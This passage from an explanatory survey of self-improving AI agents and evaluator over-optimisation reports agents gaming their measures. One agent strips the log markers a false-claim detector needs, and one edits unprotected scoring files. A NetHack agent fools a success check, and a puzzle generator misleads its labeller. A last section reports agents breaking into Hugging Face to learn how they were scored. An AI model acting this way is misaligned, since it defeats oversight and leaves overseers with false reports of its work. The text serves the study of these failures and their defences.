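A Gödel machine may change its own utility function, but only if the new function is provably better by the standard of the old one. This rule is much stricter than replacing a grader when a challenger scores higher on an anchor, but it protects the original utility function even if people wrote it badly. Schmidhuber mentions environments that reward the machine for repeating one action forever, as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

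### Testing in place of proof

Nobody can write axioms that predict how a language model will behave when it gets a new tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another. Later systems therefore make the change and measure the result on a benchmark. The proof had to cover everything the change would lead to, but a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, so these systems lose the guarantee.

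Eric Zelikman and colleagues published an early version with language models, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), in 2024. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the first experiments with agents that modify their own harness, the code, prompts and tools around the model. STOP uses an improver to generate solutions to other tasks, then updates the improver based on the quality of those solutions. For the summariser, this would mean running two versions of the improver's instructions for a few rounds each and keeping the version that led to better summarisers.

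*Gödel Agent*, from the same period, changes its own code in memory while it runs. Another system, SICA, has no separate improver. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it was the first fully self-referential coding agent, meaning that the agent that does the tasks also edits its own full codebase.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues built applies the same idea to a growing population of coding agents. It began with one agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools: a command line, and an editor that could only show or replace whole files. Each round has four steps:

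1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from its archive. The odds rise with an agent's score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but they never reach zero.
2. **Diagnose.** A language model reads the parent's code and the log of one of its attempts, then describes one general improvement in the form of a request to a programmer.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which creates a child.
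4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On the main benchmark, the strongest agents go on to 200 in total. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even with a poor score.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects with hidden tests that check each repair. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50%. These figures are from 2025 and a model long out of date, but the changes behind them are still instructive. The agents learned to view files a few lines at a time and to replace single strings. They also made several attempts at a task and had another model choose the best one, so the search had added a grader inside the agent.

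The language model never changed, so the gains came from how the agents used it. The gains also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved harness solved 59.5% of the tasks, up from 19.0% with the original harness. With o3-mini, the share rose from 23.0% to 33.0%.

On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Roughly a third of the apparent gain came from the choice of tasks. The diagnosis step was another possible source of overfitting, because its prompt, which *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces, includes the hidden tests for the task. The agent never sees these tests while solving a task, and the prompt asks for improvements that aren't specific to one problem, but the tests could still have influenced the agent's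 design.

That makes results on other benchmarks more informative. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting score. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without an archive, always editing the latest working version. A bad edit then made later improvements harder. In the full search, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both. In another comparison, the original agent wrote all the changes, and progress levelled off early. This suggests that the later agents were better at writing changes, but the design assumes that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at editing itself.

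### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing, in completed searches, the score used to choose an agent as a parent with the best result any of its descendants later achieved. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA. On Polyglot, it was 0.38 and 0.27, respectively. Benchmark scores were therefore a weak guide to which agents were worth building on.

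Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses parents by the record of a whole family. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade", meaning an ancestor together with all its descendants. The estimate for agent $a$ is simply the pass rate of its clade:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

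CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its children pass 6 and 8. A's clade, which here is A and its children, has passed 12 of 30 tasks, or 0.40, and B's has passed 18 of 30, or 0.60. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A because of its own score, while the Huxley version would favour B because of its clade's score.

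For each agent, the system draws a random number from the range of pass rates consistent with its clade's record, then picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so the system sometimes picks from it even when its estimate isn't the highest. As the budget runs down, the system narrows the ranges and concentrates on the clades with the best records.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true metaproductivity of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, and that finding proofs uses no resources. The real system can only estimate metaproductivity. On SWE-bench, the estimate's correlation with later success was 0.78, after removing the results that overlapped with the outcome it was predicting. This figure gives more weight to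 agents with more tests. Without that weighting, the correlation was 0.51, not far above the older methods' 0.41 and 0.44. On Polyglot, the estimate had a large advantage over the older methods with or without the weighting.

All three methods then started from the same agent and got 800 task attempts:

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
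| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The last two differ by two tasks out of 60. The saving in computation is clearer, with 517 processor-hours used instead of 1,231 on SWE-bench, and 347 instead of 2,385 on Polyglot. Part of this saving comes from running tests and edits in parallel.

A clade's record also combines the parent's programming ability with its ability to write changes. Children inherit their parent's code, so they may do well because the parent was a good programmer, even if it was no better than others at writing changes. Separating the two abilities requires an experiment that transfers the improver without the task solver.

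### Making the improver editable

Jenny Zhang led the work on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, HyperAgents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step was fixed and written for coding. Its design also worked only because the benchmark tasks and the self-edits were both programming. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

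A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself. The first version was deliberately simple. Its task agent made a single call to a language model, and its meta agent's instruction was essentially to modify any part of the codebase.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. On the full Polyglot benchmark, HyperAgents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, although HyperAgents had no diagnosis step written for coding. In the main experiment, each search worked on paper review and reward design at once. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In reward design, it practised on walking and its final test was on jumping, as in the Red Queen experiment.

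The table gives median scores on held-out tests, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent frozen at its first version | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
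| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Much of the rise in the paper review score, from 0 to 0.710, came from learning to format answers correctly. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so that score is weak evidence of how well the model judges papers. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent that always answered "accept" in the right format would have scored about 0.5.

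The frozen meta agent usually failed to fix even that. The ablation therefore shows that self-editing can repair a very poor improver. The customised Darwin Gödel Machine is the better comparison for judging whether self-editing beats a competent one. HyperAgents had the higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. HyperAgents did save people the work of customising the diagnosis step for each new task.

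### Moving the improver to a new task

To find out what the search had learned, Zhang and colleagues moved its products to a task they had held back: grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They measured the gain after $k$ new agents as

$$\text{imp@}k = S(\text{best of the } k \text{ new agents}) - S(\text{starting agent}),$$

where $S$ is the score on the test set. They picked the best agent on separate validation problems and kept the meta agent frozen, so that it could improve the task agent but not itself. From each earlier search they took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot within a few edits. They then transferred its two parts separately and together.

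| Transferred from the earlier search | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both parts | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all of the gain came from the improver rather than the task solver. In a similar test, improvers from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine produced a median gain of zero.

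The starting agent again failed on format, so part of the 0.620 comes from the same easy repair, but that can't explain all of it. There are four possible grades, and the two most common account for about 35% each, according to a prompt that one of the agents wrote for itself. An agent that always gave one of those two grades in the right format would therefore score about 0.35. The transferred improvers did much better than that on a subject they had never worked on.

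### Memory, tracking and tools

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general-purpose equipment that the meta agents built for themselves, without instructions to do so. Some of it is ordinary software engineering:

- **Analysis of results.** Later meta agents read recent evaluation files, counted successes and failures, and put the summary into their own prompts before making a change.
- **Performance tracking.** One tracker stored every score and compared the average of the last five versions with the average of the five before.
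- **Planning by budget.** With more than five rounds left, the prompt encouraged fundamental changes. With one or two left, it asked for cautious fixes.
- **Memory.** The agents kept dated notes on what had worked and why.

In one search, version 55 reviewed papers with 63% accuracy but rejected too many good ones. Version 64 was better balanced, with 61% accuracy. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. According to the notes from the search, phrases such as "critical yet fair" had made the reviewer lenient, and the next version replaced them with explicit grounds for rejection. A similar lesson in another note was that structured procedures work better than telling a model to adopt an attitude.

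Documentation was the most useful addition for reward design. Early agents wrote rewards that referred to variables the simulator didn't have. In one search, version 8 added a list of valid variables, which eliminated those errors. Later versions added worked examples and typical sizes for each reward term.

These are the researchers' interpretations of the code. It is plausible that the memory and the tracker contributed to the transfer result, but the researchers didn't test this by removing either one.

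Some of the tools the agent built for itself also suited the benchmark more than the task. The notes written after the lenient reviewer included a target of rejecting 55–65% of papers. A prompt for the mathematics grader listed the share of solutions that should get each grade. Such quotas raise accuracy when the test has the same mix of answers as the practice data, but they contain no information about any particular paper or proof. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the paper-review results need a control for acceptance rates.

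*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its harness, especially its tools, while solving a software problem. This example and the file editor that the Darwin Gödel Machine rebuilt suggest that tools are one of the easiest places to find improvements, because a clumsy interface limits every attempt and an agent can notice the problem from its own logs.

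### What the agents couldn't edit

HyperAgents could rewrite prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the order of steps, but not the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying language model or the total number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also couldn't change how the search chose parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. A fixed evaluator doesn't rule out gaming, though, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed a check in a side experiment.

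The fixed rule for choosing parents gives agent $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores so far, and $n_i$ is the number of working children it has. Suppose the three best average 0.60. An agent with a score of 0.65 and five children gets a weight of about 0.10. One with a score of 0.50 and no children gets 0.27, so it is more than twice as likely to be the next parent.

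In a smaller experiment, the meta agent could rewrite this rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In all five runs it soon added a bonus for agents with few children, much like the rule that DUET uses to pick tasks. The average test score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant. On this evidence, the agents could rediscover textbook search methods but didn't improve on a good hand-written one.

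Other systems change different parts of themselves and keep the rest fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves its exploration policy by replaying records of past searches but does not change the coding agent.

### POISE: searching for training algorithms

All of these systems leave the language model's weights as they are. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, used agents to search for better ways of training the weights. Their system, POISE, started from GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, here eight, and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

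$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

In each round, POISE picks a past algorithm from its archive, proposes several changes, and selects one to implement. It checks that the code matches the proposal, uses the code to train a model, and tests that model on six sets of mathematics problems. A language model then explains the result, and the explanation goes into the archive with the code and scores. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the proposals and explanations, and the model being trained was the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

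One of the discoveries, validity masking, calculates the mean reward only over answers in the right format. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0, and an answer in the wrong format earns −1. If a group of eight contains one correct answer, three wrong ones in the right format and four in the wrong format, the mean over all eight is −0.375. The three wrong answers are above that mean, so training makes them more likely. With validity masking, the mean is 0.25 and the three wrong answers fall below it.

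The other main discovery is more doubtful. Xia and colleagues credit "analytic-variance scaling", which replaces the standard deviation with

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\textstyle\sum r_i^2 - \mu^2},$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. But this is just another way to write the standard deviation that GRPO already uses. Apart from how they avoid dividing by zero, the two formulas are the same. The variant's immediate ancestor had scaled rewards over a whole batch, so for that lineage the change was real, but it mostly restored what GRPO did. The same variant also had a stricter penalty for bad formatting and a different setting for randomness, and Xia and colleagues say that the gain should be credited to the whole set of changes.

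In a search over 64 algorithms, including GRPO itself, the best overall score rose from 47.8 to 52.5. Most of the gain came from one test, the 2025 AIME competition, where the number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 to 13 out of 30 (26.7% to 43.3%). The test has a weight of 0.2 in the overall score, so those five extra problems account for 3.3 points of the gain. Scores on two of the six tests fell slightly. The overall score also guided the search, so the gain would probably be smaller on a fresh set of problems.

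POISE provides independent support for judging a candidate by its descendants. In 11 of 21 rounds of parent selection, the highest-scoring parent did not lead to the best descendant. The winning algorithm descended from one that had scored 44.2, well below GRPO.

The search improved the algorithm used to train a small mathematics model, but that model played no part in the search. Gemini proposed the changes, and its weights stayed the same throughout. For the improvement to be recursive, researchers would have to train the proposing model with the new algorithm and then show that it proposes better algorithms.

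### Better, better at improving, and accelerating

Descriptions of these systems often run together three claims that need different evidence.

**The system gets better at the task.** Showing this requires a higher score on tasks the search never used, and several systems have achieved one. On SWE-bench Lite tasks that its search had not used, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting version. HyperAgents also improved a human-designed grader for Olympiad proofs, raising its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. This gain is smaller than the gains from a starting score of zero, but it is more realistic because the starting grader already worked.

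**The system gets better at improving.** Here the comparison is between an early improver and a late one, given the same starting agent and the same budget. Writing $G(M)$ for the gain that improver $M$ achieves under those conditions, the claim is

$$G(M_{\text{late}}) > G(M_{\text{early}}).$$

A rising task score can't establish that the improver itself has got better, because a fixed improver can also raise the score round after round. The HyperAgents transfer test rightly compares an early improver with a late one, and the late one did better by a wide margin. The test covered one new task and the early improver was very weak, so the claim has good support, but only in a narrow setting.

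**Improvement accelerates.** For this, each generation of improver has to add more than the previous one did:

$$G(M_2) - G(M_1) > G(M_1) - G(M_0)$$

If three successive improvers produced gains of 10, 20 and 25 points, the system would be getting better at improving, but by less each time. Nobody has shown this kind of progress accelerating in these systems, and the HyperAgents results point the other way. Fifty rounds of mathematics grading with the improver frozen ended at 0.630. Zhang and colleagues reached 0.640 when they started from the same transferred hyperagents, ran 200 rounds and let the improver keep editing itself. The transferred improver gave the search a head start, but a search from scratch nearly caught up, reaching 0.610 in 200 rounds, which was not significantly different.

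Zhang and colleagues say that they have not established self-accelerating improvement and that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and evaluator are fixed. Scores also become harder to raise as they approach the maximum, which could hide some acceleration. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, similarly conclude that some systems in the wider literature have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliable acceleration.

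A proper test would also need to control for computation. HyperAgents measures progress by round, so a system's improvement could appear to speed up just because its later rounds used more computation.

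## How optimisers exploit the measures they are scored on

A rising score can mislead people even when the evaluator is unbiased on average and nothing in the loop exploits it. Evaluators make random errors, and a search that keeps the top scorer tends to keep a candidate whose score was raised by those errors. It is easy to calculate the size of this effect and the point at which a longer search starts to produce worse results.

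### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose each candidate's score is

$$S = Q + Z,$$

where $Q$ is its true quality and $Z$ is an independent error. Let both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, so that scores have variance 2. A loop scores 1,000 candidates and keeps the best. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve with variance 1 averages 3.24, and the scores spread $\sqrt{2}$ times as widely, so the winner scores about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a formula that gives its expected quality, which for means of 0 is

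$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s \times \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected quality is about 2.3, and the other 2.3 points of its score are luck. Scoring the winner again with a fresh error would give about 2.3 on average.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's expected quality | Quality of the truly best candidate |
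|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Quality rises in every row, so the search still works in this example, but the score overstates quality by a growing amount. A worse evaluator also makes the results look better. If the error variance rises from 1 to 4, the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 scores about 7.2 but has an expected quality of only 1.45.

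### Why rare, large errors are worse

The formula assumes that errors are normal or stay within narrow bounds. Under a normal distribution, an error of 10 practically never happens. But real evaluators often have errors that are zero for most candidates and enormous for a few. For example, a bug might give full marks to an empty file. The step bonus in the DoorKey example was an error of this kind, because the agent could collect it hundreds of times in one episode.

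Suppose a candidate scores 20. If quality and error are both normal, the most likely explanation is 10 points of each, because one value of 20 is far more improbable than two values of 10. If instead the probability density of a large error $z$ falls only as $1/z^3$, an error of 20 is just 14% less likely than an error of 19, while a quality of 1 is 39% less likely than a quality of 0. The most likely explanation is then 0.15 points of quality and 19.85 of error.

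For a score of 10, the same calculation gives 0.31 points of quality, so at scores this high, a higher score indicates lower quality. A short search usually finds no large errors and picks a fairly good candidate. When a search runs long enough to find large errors, the expected quality of the candidate it picks falls back towards that of one chosen at random.

### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in reward models. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the "gold" model) instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models (the proxy) and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

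They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the distance between the original and the optimised model (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence), these formulas fit the gold score $R$:

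$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the squared distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, or about 147 answers, and returns to zero at $d = 4$, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

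Larger proxies with more training data reached higher peaks. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also point out that normally distributed noise can't explain the curves, because it would never make the gold score fall. Either the errors had heavier tails or the proxies were systematically wrong.

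These experiments are from 2022 and used models from the GPT-3 family, so only the shape of the curves is still of interest. The gold standard was also a model, whose labels had none of the inconsistency of human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found curves of a similar shape for methods such as direct preference optimisation, which over-optimise even though they need no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a simpler curve. Correcting for answer length, which smaller models exploited more, didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

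### When the criterion itself is wrong

Repeated measurement reduces random error but can't correct a criterion that favours the wrong goal. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves how a search behaves under such a criterion in a simple evolutionary model.

A population has two possible actions, and in each generation only one of them succeeds. Members who chose the other leave no offspring. The population grows fastest if the share $f$ that chooses action A equals the probability $p$ that A succeeds, because a population that always made the same choice would eventually die out. Lo and Zhao define the error as the growth lost by choosing any other share:

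$$\mathcal{R}_p(f) = p\,[\log p - \log f] + (1-p)\,[\log(1-p) - \log(1-f)]$$

In each generation, an agent creates $n$ variants of its behaviour, keeps the one closest to the evaluator's target $\tilde{p}$, and then moves a little closer by learning. The theorem shows that if $\tilde{p}$ differs from the true target $p$, the measured error still shrinks to zero, and shrinks faster the more variants the agent creates. But the true error settles at $\mathcal{R}_p(\tilde{p})$, which is above zero and doesn't depend on $n$.

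Suppose the right share is 60%, the evaluator's target is 70% and the agent starts at 40%. With the settings from Lo and Zhao's simulations, learning alone eventually removes about 19% of the remaining measured error per generation. Adding one variant per generation raises this to about 56%, and adding an unlimited number raises it to about 80%. The true error ends at 0.023 in all three cases.

The true error started at 0.081, so the agent did improve. But it passed the right answer on its way from 40% to 70%, and the error then rose again, much as in the reward-model curves. If the evaluator's target had been 50%, the true error would have fallen to 0.020 and stayed there. With a target of 10%, it would have risen to 0.75, about nine times its starting value. More search brings the agent to the evaluator's target sooner, so whether it does more harm depends on where that target is.

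The model also contains a group that already behaves correctly. Actual reproduction favours this group regardless of the evaluator's criterion, so the population eventually recovers. With the target at 70%, the population's remaining error shrinks by only about 4% per generation, and recovery is slower when the wrong target is closer to the right one. A slightly wrong criterion does little damage, but it takes the longest to show up in real outcomes.

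All of this assumes two actions and a wrong target that stays fixed. Lo and Zhao don't estimate how often real evaluators are wrong or by how much. Doing so requires evidence from actual searches.

### Programs that ignored a size limit

The simplest failures happen when a requirement is missing from the evaluator. A language model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt. For long prompts this store, the KV cache, can take up as much memory as the model, so engineers write policies that discard the results for less important tokens. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise such policies. They scored each policy by how accurately a model using it performed a set of long-prompt tasks.

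Two of four search runs produced programs that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model with no compression. This was suspiciously good, because the programs were supposed to discard 88% of the tokens. The researchers checked individual tokens and found that both programs kept all of them. Each program ranked the tokens correctly, but an edit had removed the few characters of code that cut the list to the permitted length. The evaluator measured accuracy but did not count the tokens. With the limit enforced, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The project's best policy, from a different run, scored 84.6.

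Nothing here suggests that the language model was trying to get around the limit. Leaving out a few characters is an ordinary programming slip, but an edit with this slip gets the top score, so the selection rule chose it. Even a rare slip can turn up in a long run. If it happens in one edit out of 1,000, a run of 500 edits has a 39% chance of containing it, and a run of 1,500 has a 78% chance.

In a longer run of 1,500 rounds, the same exploit displaced a good program. By round 1,073 the search had found a program that scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 that the project's best policy scored at that level of compression. By round 1,264 a program with the same missing cut had replaced it as the best candidate, with a score of 95.6. This time the edit was in a part of the file that comments marked as off limits, but the search software didn't enforce those marks and the language model's prompt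 didn't mention them.

Poudel and colleagues then added a check on the number of tokens at every stage. A program that fails the check counts as invalid, however high its accuracy score. They noticed the problem because they knew what a model without compression would score and could therefore recognise an implausibly high result, but many tasks have no such known upper limit.

### Winning on the search tasks

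An evaluator can check everything it should on each task and still mislead, because it covers only some of the tasks that matter. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) searched for better harnesses for agents that write secure code. In each task, the agent had to replace a section removed from a real program with a known security flaw. The completed program had to pass its tests and withstand a working attack.

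Yu and colleagues ran one variant of their system as a comparison. All its solutions to the 30 search tasks worked and blocked the attacks, compared with 46.7% for the starting harness. But when they read the agent's code, they found that it was not secure. This variant could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new version that didn't lower the share of working solutions. The agent had no access to the scoring files, so the fault was in using the same tasks to guide the search and to judge its results. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the measured security carried over to other code.

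They also tested how much of each ordinary method's gain carried over to new tasks with unfamiliar kinds of bug. The figures show the gain in security over the starting harness, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Meta-Harness is an existing method that rewrites a whole harness at once.

| Method | Gain on search tasks | Gain on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, scored on working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 |
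| Meta-Harness, scored on security only | +13.3 | +3.3 |
| Meta-Harness, scored on both | +16.6 | +3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, one combined score | +20.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +20.0 |

With 30 tasks in each set, one task is worth 3.3 points, so several of these differences amount to a single task. The loss for the Darwin Gödel Machine is larger, about six tasks, because its evolved code relied on assumptions about the bugs. One harness treated every bug as a certain kind of faulty read in text decoding, and another treated every bug as a write past the end of a buffer. Those assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks to raise the score. Harmony Harness has a step that looks for such assumptions and moves or rewrites them, and it kept just over half of its gain. That is the best result in the table, but the search score still overstated the improvement in security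 by almost a factor of two.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, looked for similar problems in programs that manage computer systems. Their tool takes a program written by people and a version evolved by AI, and it searches for valid inputs on which the evolved version does worse. Across 30 evolved programs, from three search systems, two language models and five applications, it found 49 distinct weaknesses:

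- 25 cases of slower running
- 11 cases of higher memory use
- 7 crashes or invalid results
- 6 cases of worse output quality

Only the last group clearly fits the usual idea of overfitting, in which a program does well on the benchmark's inputs but worse on others. Most of the rest involve drawbacks that the benchmark score doesn't measure.

One application places language models on graphics processors so that no processor runs short of memory. The human-written program has 45 lines and makes one pass over the processors for each model. A version from the search system OpenEvolve has 66 lines and, for each processor, also checks all the others. With 100 processors, that is roughly 10,000 comparisons per model instead of 100. It also tends to place large models first, which worked well on the benchmark but can go wrong when many small models are busy. A version from another system, Engram,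 has 456 lines and got a higher benchmark score, but it slows down quickly as the number of processors grows, and a scheduler is of little use if demand has changed by the time it finishes.

Zhou and colleagues fed the weaknesses back into the search and penalised programs that had them. The final programs avoided those weaknesses, but their benchmark gains shrank, and some scored close to the human version. Part of the original gain had therefore come from sacrificing speed or reliability. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent the weaknesses.

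The tool searches only for inputs on which the evolved program performs worse. Almost any change to a rule of thumb will make it worse on some input, so the 49 weaknesses found in 30 programs don't show how often the evolved programs fail or how often they would do better in normal use.

### Interfering with the measurement

A candidate can also change the information the evaluator receives. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine aimed to stop coding agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. The evaluator detected false claims using special markers in the agent's logs. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. The evaluator could then no longer detect false claims, and the underlying problem remained.

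The agent had no permission to edit the evaluator, but the evaluator relied on logs produced by the code under test. Changing that code could therefore remove the information the evaluator needed. Keeping the scoring program fixed doesn't prevent this; the logs would also have to come from somewhere the agent can't edit.

To test a more direct exploit, Yu and colleagues removed the protections around their scoring files. The agent edited the evaluator, and every measure then showed 100%. Their normal setup runs each test in an isolated container and restores the scoring files after every change to the harness. They note that the published Meta-Harness code has no such protections.

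Agents can get a failed task counted as a success without editing any code. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to play NetHack, a game set in a dungeon. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. It was scored as succeeding in 40% of attempts, far more than expected, but it had stayed on the first level. There it killed and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other creatures change their appearance at random. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the success check counted the task as complete.

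Earlier algorithms had never found this loophole. The researchers who trained the agent suspect that it did because it explored more thoroughly, with rewards that a language model had helped to shape. That is consistent with errors in the evaluator being rare, since a stronger search reaches parts of it that weaker searches never tested. Finding no exploits with last year's optimiser is therefore weak evidence that a measure will be reliable with this year's.

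More ability doesn't always lead to more gaming, though. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that learned Minecraft from videos of human players. It could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it and still get the reward. A version trained only on the first minutes of human games, in which players make basic tools properly, didn't exploit this flaw. The false items can't be used to make anything else, so an agent that already knows how to craft gets more reward by crafting properly.

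### Comments that misled a grader

When a language model does the grading, the text it reads can influence the grade. *ACES* (2023), by Pourcel and colleagues, describes a system that generates programming puzzles to cover as many combinations of skills as possible. One language model writes a puzzle for a combination such as recursion and string handling. After the system checks that the puzzle can be solved, another model labels the skills it requires, and the label determines the puzzle's place in the system's archive.

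In a test that started with only three puzzles, the generator began to put comments at the top of its code that listed impressive skills, while the code below did something simple and unrelated. The labelling model copied the skills from the comments, so the archive seemed more varied than it was.

Dharna and colleagues describe this as a generator learning to lie to its judge. The original paper supports a simpler explanation. The generator's prompt named the target skills, so it isn't surprising that the model repeated them in a comment. The puzzles with wrong labels then fell into rare categories. The system favoured rare categories when choosing examples for the next round, so it gave the generator more and more puzzles with misleading comments. The errors could spread this way even if the generator's weights never changed and it had no aim of deceiving anyone.

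The fix was to keep the requested skills out of the description that the labelling model reads. This works for puzzles, where the code contains all the evidence. This is harder for work such as a research paper, where the author's description is much of what the grader has to judge.

### Agents that tried to find out how they were scored

In all of these cases, selection or training found the exploit over many attempts. An agent that can reason about its own evaluation might look for an exploit within a single attempt. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the agents' main motive seems to have been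 to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

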